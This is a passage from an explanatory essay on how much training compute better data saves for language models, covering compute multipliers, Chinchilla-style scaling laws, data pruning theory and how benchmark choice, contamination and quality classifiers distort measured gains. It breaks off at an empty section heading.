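# How much training compute better data saves: curation, synthetic data and the returns to data research

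## What is an effective compute multiplier?

An effective compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement in training cuts the computation an AI model needs to reach a given level of performance. If cleaning the training text lets a developer produce an equally good model with half the computation, the cleaning has a multiplier of 2. Researchers also call this number a compute-equivalent gain. Because it applies to any change to training, they can use it to compare different kinds of work, such as redesigning the model, tuning the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, or discarding half the text.

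Most research on these multipliers concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers have found very large compute savings over the past decade, usually called "algorithmic progress". An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that this term is probably a misnomer, because much of the saving may have come from better data rather than better algorithms.

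### Pretraining and what it costs

A language model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model a great deal of text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the text slightly better. The text is divided into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Developers also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks.

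Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, in what people usually call the Chinchilla study after the model it produced:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the part of the text that no model could predict. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of data. Both shrink as power laws, so each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in N or D. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a bigger model and more tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss, and in the Chinchilla study it was roughly 20 tokens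 per parameter.

The budget itself comes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. For nearly all purposes one rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, running forward through the model to make a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Running backward to work out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which makes six in total. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so for them N counts only the active parameters. D counts tokens processed, so a dataset counts twice if the model makes two passes through it.

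The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the documents, but this is usually small. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ that Erben and colleagues report from the detailed calculation.

The rule does not include the quality of the text, so training on a trillion tokens of spam takes exactly as much compute as training on a trillion tokens of textbooks.

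### From a higher score to a smaller budget

The choice of text can still change the result a good deal. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on different datasets, using a trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP by the rule above, for each model. The average score over ten tasks was 60.1 with Nemotron-CC-HQ, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, all of which are collections of filtered web text.

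A seven-point gain is hard to interpret, because moving from 53 to 60 may be easy on one benchmark and very hard on another. It would help to know how much more compute a model trained on the weaker dataset would need to reach 60.

Researchers measure the compute multiplier by training the same recipe at several compute budgets and plotting performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. A recipe consists of the data and the model recipe, which covers the architecture, the optimizer and the other settings. The points form a rising curve. A better dataset gives a second curve, which lies above the first and therefore also to its left. The vertical gap between the curves is the gain in score at equal compute. The horizontal gap gives the compute multiplier, which is the factor by which the better dataset reduces the compute needed to reach the same score.

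Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the idea with training costs in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. An innovation with a multiplier of 2 would cut the cost of that result to $5 million, and the cost of a $100 million result to $50 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and occasionally about 10×.

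*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier by comparing a new recipe, B, with a reference recipe, A, which is the older dataset or method. If B needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance that A reaches with compute C, then f(C) is the multiplier of B at C. The multiplier is written as a function because it can depend on the compute budget. If the two recipes' performance curves run parallel on the logarithmic compute axis, f is constant and "4×" describes it fully, but if the gap between the curves changes, "4×" applies to only one budget.

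Two runs almost never reach exactly the same loss, so researchers have to interpolate between runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares optimizers, draws straight lines between neighbouring runs of the reference method and reads off the budget at which that method would have matched the new one. When there are only a handful of published models and no curve to read from, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, look for a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger model without it. If the larger model used ten times the compute, the improvement is worth at least 10×.

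### A worked example

Take an invented case. A team trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from an old dataset, and it scores 50% on some benchmark. The run costs 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team then trains an identical model on a new dataset and watches the score as training goes on. It reaches 50% after 25 billion tokens, at a cost of 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The multiplier of the new dataset, relative to the old one and at that score, is

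(6 × 10²⁰) / (1.5 × 10²⁰) = 4

Because the model stayed the same size, the compute ratio equals the token ratio, 100 to 25. If the team had also changed the model's size, it would have had to calculate the full compute for both training runs. A related measure, the data-efficiency multiplier, counts examples rather than operations. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fixes a reference training method and calculates how many data points that method would need to match a given loss. Both measures give 4 in the invented case, but they can differ when a model makes several passes over scarce text, because each pass uses compute without adding new examples.

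The team is unlikely to stop at 25 billion tokens. Suppose it uses the full 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train on the new dataset. If the multiplier is still 4 at this higher level of performance, the model will be as good as one trained on the old data with 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run's effective compute is therefore 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is the compute it used times the multiplier relative to a stated reference.

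An effective compute multiplier depends on the reference model and the measure of performance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis of compute limits in AI regulation, point out that effective compute has no meaning until both are named, as in "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger modern models, all built the same way. The series' multiplier stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer, but it grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an architecture that language models used before today's Transformer, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute budgets rise. Similarly, a dataset that beats 2019's web text by 12× may beat last year's by very little.

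### Yearly rates and logarithms

A multiplier doesn't show how long the improvement took. If a multiplier m accumulated over T years, the yearly rate is its T-th root, m^(1/T). A gain of 8× over three years is 2× a year, because three doublings make eight. Dividing 8 by 3 would give 2.7× a year, which is wrong because it compounds to about 19× over three years. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured a gain of 12.0× from public datasets between 2019 and 2025, in small training runs. Over six years that is 12^(1/6), or 1.51× a year, whereas dividing 12 by 6 would give 2×.

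Some authors prefer to give the time in which the compute requirement halves, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln a months for a yearly rate a. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this conversion to compare three estimates. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which is 2.8× a year. Amodei's guess of about 4× a year means a halving every 6 months, and an estimate of 3× a year from the falling prices of open models means a halving every 7½ months. The data gain of 1.51× a year would mean a halving about every 20 months. Effective compute doubles in the time the requirement takes to halve. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the example of a requirement that halves every year, so that effective compute doubles every 12 months.

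Multipliers combine by multiplication, so it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale. A 2× improvement and an 8× improvement make 16× together if they do not interfere. That is one doubling plus three, so the larger improvement supplied three quarters of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360× for model and training methods from 2012 to 2023, of which 1,309× comes from the move to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and tokens. On the logarithmic scale, these two changes supplied 88% of the gain. Dividing 1,309 by 3,360 would put their share at 39%, which is misleading because all the other changes together amount to only 2.6×.

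Separate multipliers can be multiplied together only if the improvements do not interfere with each other. In the same study, a set of improvements whose separate multipliers had a product of 21.7× gave 7.9× when combined. Multiplying published gains therefore tends to overstate the total.

### What data work consists of

Training text comes mostly from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies most of the text in open datasets. The collection from which a developer selects text is called the pool. Extraction separates the readable text on each page from the menus and code around it. Filtering then removes text that looks worthless, using simple rules or a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that the developer can keep only the best. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The developer then chooses a data mixture, the proportions of text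 from different sources. *Olmix* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, lists web text, code, PDFs and mathematics among the sources and describes getting the mixture right as one of the messiest parts of the job, with many teams adjusting it by hand. Many developers save their best text for mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller and better mixture. A developer can also have another model write or rewrite text, which is called synthetic data.

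Patel and Han describe how public versions of this work have improved. The dataset they use for 2019, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The dataset they use for 2025, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

### Why forecasters care about the size of the savings

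Amodei argues that such savings increase spending on AI development, because a better model is worth so much that companies put the whole saving into a more capable one and then spend more. If he is right, a multiplier mainly speeds up progress. Once an innovation spreads, it also lets developers with smaller budgets train what only the largest companies could train a few years before. Multipliers complicate regulation as well. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but efficiency gains keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability.

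Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones. The essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10× a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Over three years, the best guess compounds to a saving of 1,000×, and the ends of the interval compound to 8× and 125,000×. A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability can hardly be more certain than the rate it assumes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models what happens when AI systems take over AI research, sets its baseline by pooling four published estimates of efficiency progress, so errors in those estimates carry over into its results.

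The source of the savings matters as well as their size. The crucial quantity in such models is the returns parameter, which relates research effort to efficiency. If most past gains came from a few designs that help only in very large training runs, even many automated researchers would struggle to make fast progress without ever more compute. The Epoch AI essay suggests that this bottleneck may limit data improvements less, though it adds that they could also depend on scale.

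## Why does better data save compute, and when is the saving constant?

Better text saves compute in several ways, which respond differently to scale. The simplest is that it wastes fewer tokens. By the 6ND rule, a token takes the same compute to train on whatever it contains, and much web text contains very little information. *InfoLaw* (2026), a study of how quality and repetition affect scaling, sorts web documents by the combined scores of two quality classifiers. Its low-scoring examples are mostly adverts or text with hardly any information. If 60% of the tokens in a training set teach the model nothing, removing them lets it learn as much from 40 billion tokens as it would have from 100 billion, which is a multiplier of 2.5.

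Duplicate pages also waste tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the expected share of duplicates rises with the size of the sample. A small random sample of the web rarely includes both copies of a page, whereas a large one often does. An experiment on a small sample will therefore tend to understate how much compute deduplication saves in a large run.

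Better data can also resemble the tests more closely, as textbooks resemble exam questions. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) plots models' loss on one body of text against their loss on another, and finds that changing the pretraining data shifts these curves more than changing any other ingredient of training it tested. Two models trained on different data can therefore predict one kind of text equally well but differ a good deal on another, and a dataset's multiplier can be much larger on science questions than on conversation.

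The remaining mechanism is that junk data can take up a model's limited capacity. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that must learn k separate tasks, some useful and some junk, through a bottleneck of width r. If r is at least k, the best model learns all the tasks and the junk does no harm. If r is smaller than k, the model must omit some components, and its extra error is the sum of their squared strengths. A component is stronger when its task comes up more often, so common junk can displace rare but useful material.

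Real Transformers behaved similarly when Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to a 670-million-token sample of the web. A model with 15 million parameters stayed worse with any amount of shuffled text than with the clean sample alone. At 330 million parameters, every amount except the largest gave a better model than the clean sample did after about 11 billion tokens of training. The shuffled pages were new to the model and still showed which words occur together. Filtering out such text frees capacity in a small model, but this matters less in a large one.

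### The scaling law in numbers

The scaling law shows what these mechanisms do to the multiplier:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the final losses of more than 400 models. E is the text's inherent unpredictability, and the other two terms are the added loss from having only N parameters and D training tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they fall as the model and the dataset grow.

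The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own Chinchilla model on 20. The refitted law agrees with 20:

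L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The model penalty is 0.357 and the data penalty is 0.356, so the predicted loss is 2.530. Doubling the tokens would divide the data penalty by 2^0.3658, or about 1.29.

### If each token is worth q tokens

Suppose that curation makes each new token worth q old ones, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. Training on D new tokens then gives the same loss as training on qD old ones:

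L_new(N, D) = L_old(N, qD)

The new run costs C = 6ND. The old run that matches it costs

6 × N × qD = q × 6ND = qC

This holds for every N and D, so it also holds for the best split between model size and tokens at any budget. Training on the new data with budget C gives exactly the same loss as training on the old data with budget qC, so the compute multiplier is q at every scale.

The argument assumes only that D enters the loss as qD. It does not use the power laws, so it would also hold under a different formula, such as the law in *Skaling* (2026), which couples model size and data instead of giving each a separate term.

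With q = 4, the example model trained on 20 billion new tokens has a data penalty of 0.214 and a loss of 2.389. To match that loss on the old data, the same model would need 80 billion tokens and 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team can do better still by training a larger model on fewer tokens, because adding parameters now helps more than adding tokens. For the same 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the optimum under the refitted law is about 1.9 billion parameters and 10.5 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 2.374. If the team kept the 1-billion-parameter model and compared it with the best models the old data could produce, it would measure a multiplier of only about 3.5.

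The ideal number of tokens per parameter falls from about 23 to 5.5 in this example. If α and β are equal, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumes in fitting the law to the web dataset C4, the ratio falls by a factor of exactly q. There is some evidence for the predicted fall. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek found a lower ratio was best when training on better data.

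Researchers have converted data quality into a number of tokens in several ways. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) calculates "effective training tokens" from a text's diversity and how synthetic it is, as measured with a teacher model. Across more than 200 small models, accuracies estimated this way had a 0.83 correlation with the true ones.

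Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) tested this more directly in *Scaling Laws Revisited*. They replaced half the tokens in some C4 documents with random ones, varying the share of damaged documents from zero to 50% in datasets of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. They defined the quality Q as the share of undamaged documents and fitted a data penalty of B/(DᵝQᵞ), which makes the effective number of tokens D × Q^(γ/β).

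The fitted γ was 0.40. It describes the effect of data quality on the loss, and dividing it by β gives the effect on the number of tokens. Since β was also 0.40, the effective number of tokens is D × Q. If half the documents are damaged, the dataset is worth half as many tokens, and replacing the damaged documents with clean ones has a multiplier of 2. Subramanyam and colleagues take a γ below 1 as a sign that models tolerate moderate damage well, but this is true only of the loss, not of the number of tokens. One formula fitted all three dataset sizes well, which is consistent with a constant multiplier. However, all these runs used one small model, so we can't tell from them whether the noise would have hurt a larger one less.

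The value of a token need not be constant. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar coefficient in the data term for repeated and rewritten text, but the coefficient varies with model size, tokens per parameter and the ratio of derived to fresh text.

### If the exponent changes

Curation might also change β, so that the data penalty falls at a different rate. Let the new data have the constants B′ and β′. At a fixed model size, the multiplier is the number of old tokens that give the same penalty as D new ones, divided by D:

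multiplier = (B/B′)^(1/β) × D^(β′/β − 1)

If β′ equals β, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant. If β′ is larger, the multiplier grows with the number of tokens, and if β′ is smaller, it shrinks. Suppose that a new dataset has a multiplier of 2 at 10 billion tokens:

| New tokens | β′ 10% below β | β′ equal to β | β′ 10% above β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
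| 1 trillion | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 trillion | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A 10% change in the exponent can erase the gain or double it over a thousandfold increase in tokens. If the developer enlarges the model in proportion to the data, a thousandfold increase in tokens requires roughly a millionfold increase in compute, and the multipliers end at almost the same values.

Such a change is hard to detect. Ten percent of β is about 0.037, and Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of β has a standard error of 0.02 even with 240 runs. With β measured that precisely for each of two datasets, the datasets could easily look alike in small experiments and still have very different multipliers in a frontier run.

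A closer match to the test can also lower E, the loss floor, which makes the multiplier grow with compute. Suppose a new dataset lowers the floor by 0.02 and changes nothing else. Under the refitted law, its multiplier is about 1.2 at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, where both penalties are still large, and about 8.6 at 10²⁶ FLOP, where reducing the loss further takes much more compute. Conversely, curation that removes a subject included in the test raises the floor, so it can appear to save compute in a small run but increase the compute needed in a large one.

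Whether real curation changes the exponents is still unsettled. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which trained a small coding model on textbook-quality material, cites earlier work with synthetic children's stories as evidence that better data can dramatically change the shape of scaling laws. In the largest study, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl and found that data changes affected both the exponents and the coefficients. Changes to model design mostly affect only the coefficients, although Gundlach and colleagues found an exception in the move from the LSTM to the Transformer.

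Ardalani and colleagues began with text filtered for how predictable it was, then removed offensive pages, badly formatted pages and exact duplicates. Over these steps the exponent α improved from 0.26 to 0.34, but β worsened from 0.23 to 0.16. B fell from 1,537 to 157, which lowers the loss, but because β also fell, the advantage in the data term narrows as the number of tokens grows. The projected loss curves of different datasets often crossed, so the best dataset in a small run was not always the best in a large one.

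It is reasonable to believe the crossings in general but doubt the individual constants. For the deduplicated text, the fitted floor, E, was 0.05. That is hard to accept as the inherent unpredictability of language when Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 1.82, even allowing for different test text. Lowering the floor and the exponent together often has little effect on the fit, so some of the reported shifts may come from the fitting procedure.

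### Pruning and faster than power-law improvement

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argues that with good data selection, error can fall faster than a power law as the dataset grows. Its theory concerns a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron labels a set of random inputs, and a "student" perceptron must learn the teacher's rule from those labels. The rule is a flat boundary between the yes and no regions, and examples are harder the closer they lie to it.

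The boundary is not known in advance, so the procedure first trains a rough student, called the probe. The procedure then ranks the examples by their distance from the probe's boundary, keeps a fraction f of them, and trains a new student on only those.

Without pruning, the error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times the data. Most new examples land far from the boundary, where the student already classifies them correctly. Keeping the hard examples works best when data are plentiful, because they show exactly where the boundary runs. When data are scarce, the easy examples are better to keep, since the student has yet to learn the boundary's rough direction and would overfit to the hard ones.

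How much this helps depends on f. If f stays fixed while the pool grows, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but then returns to a power law with the same exponent as without pruning, so any lasting gain is a constant multiplier. To keep the exponential improvement, the developer has to prune more severely as the pool grows, so that each example kept still adds new information. The multiplier then grows without limit, but the pool has to grow much faster than the training set.

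The ranking also has to be accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, then with a very large pool there is no benefit in keeping less than 24% of the data. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Beyond these limits, the power law returns.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers and found that errors fell faster than a power law over the range they tried. But the savings were modest on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly there, and the best could discard about 20% of the images without harm, which is a multiplier of 1.25 if the number of passes stays the same.

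Language-model pretraining rarely meets the conditions for exponential improvement. Ardalani and colleagues, for instance, applied each filter once, before training, and fitted power laws to the results. A filter with a fixed threshold keeps a roughly fixed fraction of the pool, and in that case the theory predicts that improvement will return to a power law. Web text also violates the assumption that every label is correct. A page of random characters is very hard to predict, so a rule that keeps the hardest pages would keep it.

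Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extend the theory to imperfect labels. They prove that, given an accurate ranking and abundant data, it is best to keep the hard examples if the labels are good and the easy examples if the labels are poor. In their simulations, keeping just the hard examples beat using all the data only when data were abundant and the labels were accurate.

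Dohmatob and colleagues then apply this result to published experiments that fine-tuned language models on worked mathematics problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition test, a model trained on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7%, against 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, however, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They suggest this is because the original model was already strong on typical questions and weak on the hardest ones. This fits their theory, but they infer the model's strength after seeing the results, and the experiments varied the collection of problems as well as the amount. On the hard questions, one set of 114,000 examples did worse than another of 10,000.

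## How is a data multiplier measured, and what can distort it?

If researchers knew the exact scaling laws of two datasets, they could calculate the multiplier at any budget. In practice, they estimate it from training runs, and the result depends on which runs they compare and how they test the models.

### Three methods

The strongest method is to fit a curve to each dataset's results at several compute budgets and measure the horizontal gap between the curves. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) uses this method mainly to compare architectures. Fitted curves show whether the multiplier changes with scale, which a test at a single budget cannot. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method whose multiplier is 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

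The curves are much less reliable beyond the budgets tested. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order and need more compute to train. To avoid extrapolating, they take the loss a diffusion model reached at their largest budget and find the smaller budget at which an ordinary model matches it. In their fits, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.062, so a 1% error in the loss changes the estimated compute by about 17%.

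Chen and colleagues also compare two web datasets, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. They project that matching GPT-3's scores on CORE, a set of 22 tasks, would take 1.5 to 1.6 times as much training compute with FineWeb as with FineWeb-Edu. They had to extrapolate because the models used for the fits were too small to reach those scores.

A method that uses less compute is to count the tokens needed to match a reference run, as in the invented example with a multiplier of 4. It takes only two runs, but it gives the multiplier for only one model size and one score. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, credits FineWeb-Edu with about 8× token efficiency and the synthetic dataset BeyondWeb with 7.7× faster training. Its figure for FineWeb-Edu is about five times that of Chen and colleagues, but both could be right if they are based on different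 references, benchmarks or target scores.

The choice of target score can matter a lot. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces a chart for image classifiers in which the estimated time for the required compute to halve varies tenfold with the chosen level of performance. It also distinguishes two questions that people often confuse: how much less compute the new method needs to match the old result, and how much more the old method needs to match the new one. The answers agree if the multiplier is constant but can differ widely otherwise.

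The weakest method compares finished models from different developers. According to the Hugging Face post, Ai2's OLMo 3 matches Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B with about one-sixth as many training tokens. But the models differ in much more than their data, so it would be wrong to credit the data with the whole saving.

Pooling results from many finished models helps to estimate the overall trend, but the uncertainty is still large. Ho and colleagues used over 200 published evaluations to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance halves. Their 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 64× down to 1.5× a year. The sources of the gains are also hard to identify. Their estimate implies a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested key innovations separately in small models, they could account for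 less than 10×. Other innovations in the literature added less than another 10×.

### Why most studies use benchmarks

Researchers can't rank datasets by the loss on each dataset's own text, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on one advert repeated a million times would be useless despite a loss near zero. Training on mathematics papers might produce a much better model with a high loss. In the scaling law, each dataset has its own irreducible loss, E.

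Researchers could instead measure every model's loss on the same separate text, but this favours whichever dataset most resembles that text. Most studies therefore use benchmarks, as Patel and Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Benchmarks favour some datasets too. In that study the Pile, which includes academic papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

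Accuracy is also a coarse measure, especially for small models, which guess on many questions. Chen and colleagues found that their standard models scored clearly above chance and improved fairly steadily on only 17 of the 22 CORE tasks. They therefore also measured loss on the correct answers alone, which falls as a model gives those answers higher probability, even if it still picks wrong ones. Multipliers based on accuracy fluctuated more than those based on loss.

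The scoring rule can change the multiplier even when the models stay the same. Wang and colleagues first scored their diffusion models with a common upper bound on the loss, which averages over random orders of filling in the tokens. By that measure, the models needed 17.8 times the compute of ordinary ones. When they calculated the same models' exact loss for the order the models use, the figure fell to 12.8.

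### From score errors to multiplier errors

Small errors in a benchmark score become large errors in the multiplier, because scores rise slowly with compute. If accuracy rises by s points for each tenfold increase in compute, an error of e points changes the multiplier by a factor of

10^(e/s)

With s = 5, an error of 1 point is a factor of 10^0.2, or 1.58. A dataset with a true multiplier of 2 could then appear to have one of 3.2 or 1.3. The table gives the factor for other values:

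| Points gained per tenfold compute | Error of 0.5 points | Error of 1 point | Error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.78 | 3.16 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.58 |

If the two scores in a comparison each have an independent standard error of 1 point, their difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is a factor of 1.9 in the multiplier when s = 5. Researchers can reduce this error by repeating each run with different random seeds, which change the model's starting parameters and usually the order of the data. Four runs per dataset would halve the error in points and reduce the factor to about 1.4.

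Noise can also make the new dataset look better than it is. If a team stops counting at the first checkpoint that reaches the target score, a lucky fluctuation can end the count too early. Patel and Han also use the first point that reaches the target, but they average the curve over at least three seeds, which makes this less of a problem.

### Benchmarks that resemble the classifier's favourite text

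Running more seeds does not help if the benchmark favours one of the datasets. This is a particular concern with quality classifiers, because developers often train them to recognise text that looks like encyclopedia articles, explanations or answers to questions, and many benchmarks consist of questions about the same sort of material.

The most detailed study of this is by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*. Their pool was RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They trained each classifier to distinguish pages in the pool from a small "high-quality" set, then kept the top-scoring fraction of the pool and trained models with 350 million parameters on it. The high-quality sets included OpenOrca (instructions and answers), KnowledgePile (web pages about specialist knowledge) and the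 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training.

Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, and the classifier trained on ARC-Easy gave the best results. But for every high-quality set except ARC-Easy, the models' loss on that set first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the high-quality set than no filtering.

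The explanation is that the classifier's score for a document x depends on a ratio:

p_high(x) / p_pool(x)

A document's score is how common that kind of document is in the high-quality set divided by how common it is in the pool of web text. A plain news paragraph might score poorly, despite being common in the high-quality set, because it is also common in the pool. The filter therefore selects only text that resembles the part of the high-quality set least like the web.

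Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top-scoring part kept falling, while the loss on the bottom-scoring part rose sharply. The top-scoring parts were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from the whole collection did not.

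A model trained on filtered data can outperform one trained on the text the filter was built to match. The researchers used an OpenOrca classifier to select the best 20% of the pool, a high-quality set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a new classifier with that set as its target and kept the top 1% of the pool. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8%. By the formula above, the extra 3.7 points would equal a 5.5× compute multiplier if accuracy rises 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but only 2.3× if it rises 10.

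They also proposed a test of quality that does not depend on a benchmark. Clean text passes if a model trained on it predicts dirty text better than a model trained on the same amount of dirty text. With unlimited data and perfect training this could never happen, so a pass means the clean text is easier to learn from. When the dirty text contained documents with shuffled words, cleaner mixtures mostly passed, except for text with no shuffling at all. The classifier's rankings showed no such pattern. Models trained on middle-ranked documents predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%.

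Most of these experiments used one small model size and one easy benchmark, so the results may differ for larger models. The improvement on ARC-Easy was real and is useful to developers who want a model to answer school science questions, but the multiplier it implies applies only to those questions and similar tasks.

Writing style can also affect the classifier's score, even when the content doesn't change. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the averages from two other classifiers rose by over 0.4. Between 5% and just over 7% of the documents passed a common threshold only after rewriting. The study shows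 only that the scores partly measure style, because it did not train any models on the rewritten text, which may be easier to learn from.

### Leaked questions and familiar formats

An extreme case of this problem is a dataset that contains the test questions. Suppose that 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions appear with their answers in the new dataset, and the model memorises them. If it would have got half of them right anyway, its score rises by 20 questions, or 2 points. At 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that looks like a multiplier of 2.5, although the dataset has saved no compute on any other question.

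Filtering can worsen the leak of test questions into training data. If a classifier keeps a tenth of the pool but every page with test questions, each question will appear ten times as often in a training run of the same length. Developers can delete passages that match a test word for word, but reworded copies are harder to find.

A dataset can also teach the format of a test without containing its questions. *It's All Training* (2026) compares three 600-million-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining data. One was trained on synthetic text with questions and answers built in, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. At first the Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so their scores would have been a poor measure of their knowledge. After a short extra stage of training on the format, which added about 0.2% to their compute, they still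 scored 16 to 17 points below the model trained on synthetic text, so the format didn't explain the whole gap.

### Weak references

A multiplier can look large because the model used for comparison is weak. Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model whose depth increases during training, and it matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE with roughly 20 times less compute. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the new model also benefited from newer data and better training settings. Compared with a carefully tuned standard Transformer, its advantage at the same budget was only 1.8×.

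### Learning rates and unfinished runs

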